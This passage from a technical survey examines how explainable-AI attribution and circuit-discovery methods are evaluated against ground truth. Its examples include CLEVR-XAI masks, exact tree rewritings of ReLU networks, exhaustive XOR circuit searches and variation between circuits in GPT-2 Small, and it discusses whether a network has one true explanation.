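8(x₁ − 2)² + 3x₂³ − x₃⁴ + 4 ≥ 32

The researchers trained two networks that classified all 54 applications correctly. They then compared LIME's explanations of these networks with linear models fitted to the equation in the same way.

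A network can score perfectly on all 54 cases without having learned the equation. Three features with four values each give 64 combinations, and the researchers left out ten as unrealistic. Training did not determine how the networks would respond to those ten, or to values between the whole numbers. LIME may query such points, so it could describe a network accurately and still disagree with the equation.

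*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) separates the truth about the data from the truth about the model. If a network recognises cows by the grass around them, an accurate explanation of the network should highlight the grass.

The best-known attempt to bring the two together uses images of simple three-dimensional shapes. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) trained a network to answer questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Each image contains three to ten objects on a plain grey surface, so the background holds no clues to the answer. The ground truth for a simple question is a mask that covers the object the question is about. An explanation assigns each pixel a relevance value, and its score is the share of the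 total relevance that falls inside the mask.

The network answered 98.2 per cent of the 39,761 simple questions correctly. On those correct answers, the scores of four methods were:

| Method | How it assigns relevance | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | Passes the output back through the layers in shares | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients | Averages the gradient between a baseline image and the actual one, then multiplies by the difference between the two images | 0.71 |
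| Gradient | Measures how the output responds to a small change in each pixel | 0.49 |
| Gradient times input | Multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value | 0.43 |

These are best-case results, because Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings to maximise its score on this benchmark. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 with an average-colour baseline but only 0.27 with the black baseline its inventors used. Someone without a mask to score against would not know which baseline to choose.

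The scores also assume that the network gets its answer from the object in the question. To check this, Arras and colleagues repeated the test with questions about colour, which the network can answer only from that object. The three best methods scored at most 0.02 higher on these questions, so the network probably answers the other questions in much the same way.

Some of the 15 per cent of relevance that LRP puts outside the object may be correct. To find the tiny cyan sphere, the network also has to rule out the other objects, and this type of network compares pairs of locations in the image.

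For complex questions, even knowing the rule completely does not determine the mask. One such question is "How many objects are left from the grey cube?" The narrowest mask that Arras and colleagues define covers only the cube. A second mask adds the objects to its left, which the network has to count. The third includes every object selected at any step of the program that answers the question, such as other grey objects selected before the cube is found. Arras and colleagues say there is no unique way to define the relevant objects, so they provide all three masks.

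### Removing parts of the input

Researchers can avoid assumptions about what the network learned by measuring its response to a change. FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds, makes it possible to produce the same picture without the beak or the wings. The importance of a part is then

importance = output for the full image − output without the part

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend this method to black-and-white images, tables and time series. Its advantage is that the reference comes from the network under study, whether or not that network learned the intended rule. Synthetic data also lets them remove a part cleanly, whereas painting over the wings in a photograph could create a patch that itself affects the network. But even a clean picture of a wingless bird may be unlike anything in the training data.

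Removing one part at a time also misses backups. Suppose a network can recognise a species from either its beak or its wings. If only one is removed, the network can still use the other, so both get an importance of zero, even though removing both would make the network fail.

### A mechanism built into the network

Researchers can put a particular rule into a network's weights instead of hoping that training produces it. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. InterpBench is less artificial and trains transformers to follow known circuits. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs datasets with small networks whose formulas are known, so researchers can calculate the correct attributions from the formulas.

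Networks that researchers build themselves are good for exposing bad interpretability methods, because any error in the explanation must come from the method. In one case, researchers had built a network that did a two-step calculation, so they could tell that a cross-layer transcoder was wrong to represent it as a lookup table.

Akhavan Rahnama considers simple, transparent models the best source of ground truth but warns that a method may explain them well and still fail on a black box. For example, ARC has both a hand-built network and a trained one for finding the second-largest of ten numbers. A method that correctly labels every neuron in the hand-built network might be no help with the 11 neurons that ARC could not explain in the trained one.

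Knowing the mechanism also does not determine what each input's attribution should be. Logistic regression, for example, multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds the products, and converts the total into a probability. Some benchmarks treat the weights as the true attributions, which gives every case the same explanation. Akhavan Rahnama prefers the products w·x because they reflect the input values in each case. *XAI-Units* measures attributions relative to a baseline input, as many attribution methods do. These choices can produce different attributions even for a network that only adds its inputs.

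### Three right answers for a sum

Rumbelow proposes addition as an objective test for saliency methods, which score each part of an input. When a plain sum replaces the network, the true score of each part is its own value. Any method that returns something else is not working perfectly.

Take x₁ + x₂ at the point (3, 1), where the output is 4. Three standard calculations give:

| Calculation | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | What the scores measure |
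|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | The change in output for each unit of change in the input |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 1 | The amount each input adds to the total of 4 |
| Shapley values, compared with an average input of (2, 2) | 1 | −1 | The amount by which each input raises or lowers the output compared with the average case |

Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, come from game theory. They are computed by switching the inputs one at a time from the baseline to their actual values and averaging each input's effect on the output over every possible order. Here, raising x₁ from 2 to 3 adds 1 and lowering x₂ from 2 to 1 subtracts 1, in either order.

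Only gradient times input passes Rumbelow's test, but all three calculations are correct. If the inputs are the amounts that two people gave to a collection, gradient times input, (3, 1), shows how much each person gave. The Shapley values show that the first person gave more than average and the second gave less, and the gradient shows that an extra pound counts the same from either. The test can detect when a method miscalculates the quantity it is meant to measure, but only after someone has specified that quantity.

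The answer (3, 1) also depends on where zero is. If we measure both inputs from their average of 2, the point becomes (1, −1) and the function becomes x₁ + x₂ + 4. Gradient times input then gives (1, −1), the same as the Shapley values. Arras and colleagues expect that gradient times input would have scored better on their images if they had shifted the pixel values to put the grey background close to zero.

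One reply to Rumbelow was that toy networks solve only half of the problem, and success on them may not carry over to real networks, which are more complex and may be complex in different ways. The other half is to say what a good ground truth would be. Interpreting a network means reading its numbers as something, such as a representation of a car or a frequency in a signal, and researchers need an exact concept of that thing to check the interpretation. They could identify frequencies in the networks for modular addition because frequency has a precise mathematical definition. A car has no such definition, and the sum shows that "importance" has several.

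Another reply suggested judging an explanation by the failures it predicts. If a network recognises cats by their ears and whiskers, it should miss a cat whose ears are hidden and accept another animal given cat ears and whiskers. This gives a claim about features a testable meaning, but it covers only the situations someone thinks to test.

### Importance scores from an exact tree

An exact rewriting is derived from the trained network itself, which avoids the doubt about whether a toy network resembles a real one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* argues that a ground-truth explanation would itself be a good explanation, so there would be no need to evaluate others. The trees that RENTT produces are an exception because they can be far too large to read, but a computer can still use them to score shorter explanations.

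Monke and colleagues derive two scores from the effective matrix D at each leaf. For a network with one output, the scores of feature j are:

effect = Dⱼ

contribution = Dⱼ · xⱼ

The contributions and the intercept (the formula's constant term) add up exactly to the linear formula's output. For each region, Monke and colleagues average the absolute values of each feature's contributions over the samples in that region. For the whole network, they average these results across regions.

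The effective matrix of a ReLU network is its gradient, so RENTT's scores for a single input equal the gradient and gradient times input, which other methods calculate without a tree. This helps explain why LIME's scores took 300 to 500 times as much computing time as RENTT's, and SHAP's took 1,800 to 7,500 times as much.

The tree is more useful for the regional and global scores, but the global average gives every region equal weight, however many samples it contains. If a feature contributes 1 on average in a region with 99 samples and 11 in a region with one sample, its global score is 6, although its average contribution per sample is 1.1.

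Monke and colleagues first tested the scores on networks trained to compute simple functions. For |x|, RENTT gave an effect of −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, as expected. SHAP and a related method, BreakDown, gave contributions a constant 0.5 lower than RENTT's, because they start from the average output, 0.5, while RENTT starts from 0. For an output of 0.8, RENTT attributes 0.8 to x, while SHAP attributes 0.3 to x on top of the 0.5. Both attributions are consistent with the function. LIME's scores formed plateaus or a smooth S-shaped curve, depending on its settings.

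The second function was 4x₁ + x₂ plus a tiny multiple of x₃. RENTT recovered the effect of 4 for x₁. Its global contributions were 0.39 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂, close to the expected ratio of 4 to 1. Monke and colleagues compared these with two global methods, Shapley Effects and SAGE:

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RENTT contribution | 0.39 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| Shapley Effects | 0.057 | 0.0034 | 17 |
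| SAGE | 0.054 | 0.0027 | 20 |

They conclude that Shapley Effects and SAGE underestimate the features and exaggerate the lead of x₁. However, neither method is designed to recover the weights. Shapley Effects measures how much of the output's variance each feature accounts for, which grows with the square of the weight. If x₁ and x₂ vary equally, the correct ratio is 4² to 1, or 16, which is close to the reported 17. SAGE measures predictive power, which behaves similarly here.

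### The comparison on real data

On more complex datasets, Monke and colleagues measured disagreement by relative error, the typical difference between two methods' scores divided by their average size. For regression tasks, including the two simple functions, RENTT's local scores differed from those of LIME, SHAP and BreakDown by 153 to 549 per cent. For classification, they differed by 1,696 to 10,379 per cent, while the other three methods differed from one another by 44 to 496 per cent. They take this as evidence that existing methods systematically fail to capture the true importance.

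The different starting points account for part of the gap. Monke and colleagues kept the intercepts in the comparison because they consider them an inherent part of each explanation, and in the two simple cases the intercepts accounted for most of the error. In classification, the methods may also have explained different quantities. RENTT's contributions add up to the score before it is converted into a probability, while the other methods commonly explain the probability itself.

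The largest percentages are also hard to reconcile with the stated measure. If the average size is the mean absolute value of all the numbers compared, the relative error for an explanation with n numbers cannot exceed 200·√n per cent, or 2,000 per cent for 100 numbers. The 10,379 per cent figure comes from a dataset with six features and four classes, so positive and negative scores may have cancelled in the average, or the average may have left out the intercepts.

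Comparing rankings avoids the problem of scale. The global methods ranked the features in much the same order as RENTT on five of the eight datasets. One exception was the California house-price data, where RENTT put longitude first, with a score of 0.66, and gave median income 0.28. Shapley Effects put median income first and gave longitude a score near zero.

Both rankings could be right. California runs from north-west to south-east, so places with a higher latitude tend to have a lower longitude. Because RENTT reports negative contributions for both, their effects on the predicted price may largely cancel along the length of the state. Longitude could then have a large coefficient and still account for little of the variation in predictions.

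Monke and colleagues also ran the existing methods on both the networks and their trees, which give the same outputs. BreakDown's scores for the two differed by more than 200 per cent on three classification datasets but by only about 0.0005 per cent on another. Monke and colleagues infer that these methods depend on how a model is implemented. But LIME, SHAP and BreakDown use only a model's outputs, so its implementation should not affect their results. Random sampling or a difference in how the software handled the two models seems a more likely cause of the differences.

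### What the exact formula leaves undecided

Monke and colleagues acknowledge that importance has several meanings and that a comparison may favour the meaning its designers prefer. The four-region network, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), shows that this choice matters greatly even when the weights are known exactly.

At (3, 1), the network outputs 2, and the region's formula, 2x₂, does not contain x₁. But both neurons read x₁. It adds 3 to the first neuron's output and 3 to the second's, and the subtraction cancels the two. Different definitions of importance give:

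| Definition | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a small change (RENTT's effect) | 0 | 2 |
| Share of the region's formula (RENTT's contribution) | 0 | 2 |
| Fall in output when the input is set to 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value, compared with (0, 0) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Shapley value, compared with (−3, 1) | 2 | 0 |

The two scores in the third row follow from f(0, 1) = 1 and f(3, 0) = 0. The scores add up to 3, more than the output of 2, because the network needs both inputs to reach 2. In the fourth row, changing x₁ from 0 to 3 adds nothing to the output when x₂ is 0 and adds 1 when x₂ is 1, so x₁ gets the average, 0.5. In the last row, only x₁ differs from the baseline, and the output at the baseline is 0, so x₁ gets all the credit.

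These numbers are all exact. The exact weights show what the network computes at each point, but someone still has to choose which points to compare. *Position* (2026), a paper on ground truth in machine learning generally, recommends creating several ground truths for the same problem and comparing the results on each. For attributions, this would at least distinguish methods that calculate their intended quantity inaccurately from methods that are accurate but calculate a different quantity.

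The choice can have serious consequences. Suppose the output is a credit score and x₁ is 3 for applicants from one group and −3 for those from the other. For the applicant at (3, 1), RENTT gives x₁ a score of zero, which is correct for small changes within the region. But an otherwise identical applicant from the other group, at (−3, 1), gets a credit score of 0 instead of 2. An auditor who relied on RENTT's scores for the first applicant would conclude that group membership played no part.

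The tree shows this, because x₁ appears in both of the tests that lead to the leaf, but the importance scores depend only on the formula at the leaf. Monke and colleagues suggest other explanations that would use more of the tree, such as how close an input is to the next region or what change would lead to a different outcome, but leave these for future work.

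## Whether a network has only one true explanation

Attribution methods can disagree because they define importance differently. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) shows that a prediction often has more than one ground-truth explanation in terms of its input features. People can settle disagreements about what importance means by agreeing on a definition, but that does not help when two explanations answer the same question and pass the same test yet describe different mechanisms.

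Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available kind of evidence could determine its value. Suppose someone wants to know x but can measure only x + y. If the sum is 10, x could be anything, and measuring the sum more precisely doesn't help. But if they can also measure x − y and find that it is 4, x must be 7. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if the evidence rules out the other candidates.

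### Two paths to the same output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example of an explanation that is not identifiable. The input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X. The output is 1 if A or B is 1, so it always equals X.

A circuit keeps some of the components and sets the rest to 0. If it keeps only A, the output is "A or 0", which equals X. The circuit that keeps only B also outputs X, as does the circuit that keeps both. Only the empty circuit fails, because it always outputs 0. Three of the four possible circuits are therefore perfectly faithful to the network's outputs.

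A preference for small circuits rules out {A, B} but leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no other general preference can break the tie, because any reason to prefer {A} applies equally to {B}.

Changing one component at a time does distinguish the candidate circuits. The table compares the network's output with each circuit's prediction. A circuit that leaves out a component predicts that changing that component has no effect.

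| Change | Network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |

Only {A, B} is right in every row, so these tests select the circuit that the preference for small circuits had ruled out. The difference matters when editing the network, because someone who believed {A} was the whole mechanism might delete A to stop the network from ever outputting 1, but B would still produce that output.

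The paper's general definition has three parts: a distribution of questions about the network, a set of permitted explanations, and a measure of error. The score of an explanation e is its average error:

L(e) = average over questions of the error between e's answer and the network's answer

The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest score, apart from differences everyone has agreed to ignore, such as the order of the neurons. If the only question is what the network outputs for each X, then {A}, {B} and {A, B} all score 0. If the five rows of the table count equally and X is 0 half the time, then {A} and {B} each score 0.2, while {A, B} still scores 0.

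When at least one explanation is exact, requiring explanations to answer more questions can reduce the number of exact ones but can't increase it. A researcher therefore can't make an exact explanation unique by requiring it to answer fewer questions.

Large networks also contain backup paths. When McGrath and colleagues (2023) removed a component that seemed important, other parts of the network compensated, a form of backup they named the hydra effect. The general term is overdetermination, where several mechanisms are each enough to produce the same behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes it from underspecification, where the candidate explanations are so flexible that many fit the same data. Restricting the permitted explanations helps with underspecification, while overdetermination calls for more probing questions.

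### Thousands of explanations for XOR

The two-path network is artificial, so it does not show how often the problem arises in networks that have learned a task. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for the problem in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its inputs a and b is true.

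XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways. Two of them are:

- (a or b) and not (a and b)
- (a and not b) or (b and not a)

Both formulas always give the same answer, but they compute different intermediate values. When a and b are both true, both brackets are true in the first formula and false in the second.

The researchers tested two strategies for finding which steps a network uses. One starts with a circuit, which is a part of the network. They ran every possible circuit by itself and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit they kept, they then looked for a logic gate that each neuron could be computing.

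A neuron that computes ReLU(a + b) shows why this second step can have several answers. Its output is 0 if both inputs are false, 1 if one is true and 2 if both are true. The neuron can be read as an "or" gate if any output above 0 counts as "true", or as an "and" gate if only 2 does. The search rejects a reading if the gates in later layers cannot follow from it, but many combinations of readings remain.

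In the XOR network, 85 circuits passed the test. They had an average of about 536 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that hold its intermediate values. Méloux and colleagues checked each match by swapping values between runs, as Pîslar and colleagues did for sums of three numbers. A match's score, called interchange intervention accuracy, was the share of swaps that gave the predicted result. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms for XOR but found 159 ways of matching them to the network with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

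The 45,543 readings passed one set of tests and the 159 matches passed another, so the experiment does not show that thousands of explanations would pass both. Many of the readings may also be closely related, since one circuit can contain another. However, the search allowed each gate to occupy only one neuron, so it missed any reading that spreads a gate over several.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on networks trained to compute other logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

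Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because it left less spare capacity for alternative paths. The decline levelled off after four gates, and even these networks usually had many explanations.

The researchers also trained a larger network, with about 117,000 weights, to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the output. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these, so the full network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. They counted only circuits, not the algorithms that such a network could be said to follow.

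Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring simpler explanations would solve the problem, because it would mean rejecting a completely different explanation for having one more neuron. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to include a reason for anything it leaves out. In the two-path network, {A} would fail this requirement because it does not account for B.

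### When the mapping does the work

Causal abstraction, the theory behind the swap tests, describes when a simple algorithm counts as a correct high-level account of a network. It relies on a mapping from the network's internal values to the algorithm's variables. If the mapping can be any function, the mapping itself can do the computation that the researcher meant to find in the network.

Suppose the first layer of a network only copies two binary inputs, and later layers compute their XOR. A researcher who suspects that the first layer already computes XOR chooses a mapping that translates the layer's values (0, 1) and (1, 0) as "true" and (0, 0) and (1, 1) as "false". Replacing the layer's values with those from another run then always has the effect on the final output that the hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis gets a perfect score, even though it is the mapping that computes the XOR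 at that layer.

A linear mapping could not do this. It would have to add weighted copies of the two values and apply a single cutoff, and no straight line separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). Restricting researchers to linear mappings therefore rules this out, but it also assumes that networks store their variables linearly. The test could miss a variable stored in some other way.

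According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that existing causal abstraction methods can in general produce explanations for networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so any algorithm a method finds in it comes from the mapping between the algorithm and the network. Two incompatible explanations of the same network can also both get perfect scores.

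The salmon in the paper's title comes from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found activity that seemed to track the people's emotions, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The equivalent check for an interpretability method is to apply it to a network with random weights.

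*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* runs this check on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's internal values. Probes in every layer of BERT, a language model, did much better than guessing at predicting whether a film review was positive. But when the researchers compared BERT with 100 copies that had random weights, no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random ones. In a second task, identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random copies. Probes can work on random copies because much of the information is already in the words and remains after they pass through untrained layers.

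Although comparison with random networks can help identify an explanation that would fit anything, it cannot be used to decide between {A} and {B}, because both describe paths that exist.

### Seven choices and thousands of circuits

Exhaustive searches show how many explanations are possible, but a researcher normally runs one method once and reports the result. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much that result depends on the researcher's settings in GPT-2 Small, using a standard task in which the model has to complete a sentence with the right name, as in "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to".

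Mahale varied seven choices, using only options from published software:

- the objective that guides the search for a circuit
- the way of disabling components outside the circuit
- the altered prompts that supply replacement values
- the metric for judging circuits
- the threshold that determines the circuit's size
- the wording of the prompts
- the random sample of prompts

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. Each statement identified the part of the model that contributed most (early, middle or late layers) and described the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed. The program produced nine different statements from 7,561 circuits.

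The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1 per cent of the circuits, and the second most common, "late layers, sparse", came from 28.5 per cent. The table shows how often two circuits led to different statements.

| Circuits compared | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Any two circuits | 73.2% |
| Two circuits judged by the same metric | 59.4% |
| Two circuits of the same size, considering only the part of the model | 27.1% |

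Most of the disagreement therefore has to do with circuit size. The remaining disagreement, in 27.1 per cent of pairs, is still substantial, but random circuits of matching sizes disagreed more often, in 38.2 per cent of pairs. So the search picks up something about the model, but not enough to give a stable answer even about which layers matter. The choice of metric had the largest effect of the seven, and changing the random sample of prompts had almost none.

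A possible defence is that the circuits look different but do the same thing, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case. Mahale tested whether this was true here by comparing the circuits prompt by prompt. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60 per cent of prompts, only slightly more than expected by chance given how often each was right. Mahale therefore concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

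That answers the defence, but it also weakens the study as evidence that a network has many true explanations. About a third of the circuits contained only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections. Accuracy rose from around 51 per cent to 95 per cent as the circuits grew, which means many of the small ones did the task badly. When two poor circuits disagree, both may be wrong, whereas {A} and {B} in the two-path network both reproduce the output perfectly.

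The results are better evidence about the reliability of current methods than about whether a network has only one true explanation. Two careful analysts could apply the same software to the same model and reach contradictory conclusions. The study covers one model and one task, and more than half of the 15,840 combinations of settings that ran produced no circuit. Mahale plans to replicate the study on a second model, Pythia-160m.

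### Rival accounts of networks that learn groups

Researchers have also reached different conclusions from close study of the same kind of network, one that learns a group operation. A group is a collection of actions that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The network receives two reorderings and must output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing both in turn.

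*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that such networks turn each reordering into a matrix, multiply two of these matrices to get the matrix for the combined reordering, and then compare the result with every possible answer.

Stander and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* that the networks use sets of reorderings called cosets. One coset contains the 24 reorderings that move the third object to fifth place. A network can identify the combined reordering by finding which cosets contain it, without multiplying matrices.

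The two accounts can be hard to tell apart. A reordering of five objects can be written as a five-by-five matrix of zeros and ones, with a 1 in row 5, column 3 exactly when the third object moves to fifth place. That entry therefore records whether the reordering belongs to the coset. A neuron whose weights follow the entry fits both accounts, and only the later steps can show whether the network multiplies matrices or checks coset membership.

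Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) re-examined these networks in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*. They found structure that neither account had described and presented a fuller explanation as a step towards unifying the two. They also used compact proofs to compare how much accuracy each explanation could guarantee. The new explanation gave useful guarantees for many of their networks, but the earlier ones gave none on their own.

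The earlier researchers had each noticed real patterns, so the disagreement was partly about which patterns to treat as the mechanism. All three accounts can be compared by how much accuracy they guarantee. The new account did better on this test, but that does not make it the only possible explanation, and it did not provide a strong guarantee for every network.

### The case for a single explanation

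Jaburi is also one of the main defenders of the view that networks contain explanations for researchers to find. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) reason that because trained networks do well on inputs they have never seen, they must have picked up regularities in their training data, and their internal structure must reflect those regularities. They call the ideal description of that structure the network's "ur-explanation" and argue that each network has only one for a given distribution of inputs.

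They define an explanation as faithful to the extent that it matches the network's internal values at every layer, as well as its outputs. In the two-path case, the circuit {A} sets B to 0, but B equals 1 in the network whenever X is 1, so {A} fails this standard and {A, B} passes.

Nobody can look up an ur-explanation to check a proposed one against it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore adapt the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. They apply it twice:

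1. A network makes accurate predictions about new data. This would be a miracle if its internal structure did not roughly correspond to structure in the world.
2. A researcher's explanation correctly predicts the network's values at each layer and the effects of changing them. This would be a miracle if the explanation did not roughly match the ur-explanation.

The argument gives a good reason to think that a successful explanation has captured something real, but a much weaker reason to think it is the only true one, because two explanations can both be roughly right. Méloux and colleagues point to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate using either Lagrangians or Hamiltonians. The two formulations describe different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results, so their success is no reason to prefer one over the other.

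Matching every layer exactly would remove most of the freedom, but it would also limit how much an explanation could simplify. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that every network has a "straightforward explanation", a record of its whole calculation on an input. This record is completely faithful but usually explains very little. A shorter account has to leave something out. For the neuron that computes ReLU(a + b), the "or" reading ignores the difference between 1 and 2, and the "and" reading ignores the difference between 0 and 1. The exact values do not determine which of these differences a reader can ignore.

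Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept much of this. They say the best explanation depends on which concepts the reader already has and what the reader wants to do with it. A safety guarantee, for example, requires more precision than a crude adjustment. They also quote with approval the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that people can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that someone has to choose how to measure precision too. Their claim of uniqueness therefore applies to the ideal explanation, not to the shorter ones people can use.

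People may be unable to understand the ideal explanation, because a network might rely on concepts they cannot grasp, however well they are explained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's principle of explanatory optimism is the hope that this is rare or impossible. They think some version of the principle is necessary for their field to succeed, but they present it as a conjecture and don't argue that it is true.

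### Explanations as answers to stated questions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation pragmatically, as a surrogate model that answers a chosen set of questions about the network. It holds that no single explanation is correct for every purpose. But once the questions, the permitted explanations and the measure of error are fixed, it is a matter of fact which explanation does best.

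If several explanations tie, a researcher should report all of them. If the outputs are the only evidence about the two-path network, the researcher should report that either path is enough, because returning {A} alone would be arbitrary. The researcher should also report how much error remains, how uncertain the result is, and whether the same method finds something similar in a random network.

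Realists can accept the paper's argument and still believe that a network follows one true algorithm. They need evidence that singles out that algorithm, so identifiability matters to realists and non-realists alike. The paper also accepts a preference for simple explanations as a legitimate way to narrow the candidates, but the tie between {A} and {B} shows that this preference does not always leave a single candidate.

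Researchers could choose their questions so that the explanation they favour comes out best. The paper concedes that its framework does not prevent this and asks researchers to state their choices so that readers can judge them. For instance, if a researcher considered only two algorithms, readers should treat that restriction as an assumption, not a finding about the network. But disclosure helps only if readers can tell which questions are missing, which is hard when they know the network less well than the researcher.

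### Whether ground truth survives

Having many explanations would defeat the idea of ground truth if the same precise question had several conflicting answers. In the two-path network it does not:

- Is A enough to produce the right output without B? Yes.
- Does the network need A to produce the right output? No.
- Can a change to A alone alter the output? Yes, when X is 0.

The answers for B are the same, and all six are true together. The explanations {A} and {B} conflict only if each is presented as the whole mechanism. Both are correct answers to the question of which components are enough.

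Some rival explanations make conflicting predictions, so experiments can decide between them. If someone sets A to 1 while X is 0, {A} predicts an output of 1 and {B} predicts 0. The network outputs 1, so {B} is wrong about that change. By contrast, no experiment can tell the two formulations of mechanics apart. The nearest equivalent in a ReLU network is the choice between ReLU(x) and 2·ReLU(x/2), which always give the same result. Most people would call these one explanation written in two ways.

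The statements in Mahale's study conflict less clearly. "Early layers do most of the work" is neither true nor false until "work" is defined, and each metric and way of disabling components defines it differently. Some of the contradictory statements may therefore be about different things, while others come from circuits too inaccurate to support any conclusion.

The true explanation therefore depends on the question, but a precise question has an objective answer. Anyone with the weights can check it by changing a component and running the network. It is harder to know which changes to try. The two-path network has only two components, and its designers knew that they were redundant. In a large network, a backup path may operate only in certain contexts, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls it an open problem to find the interventions that would reveal such paths.
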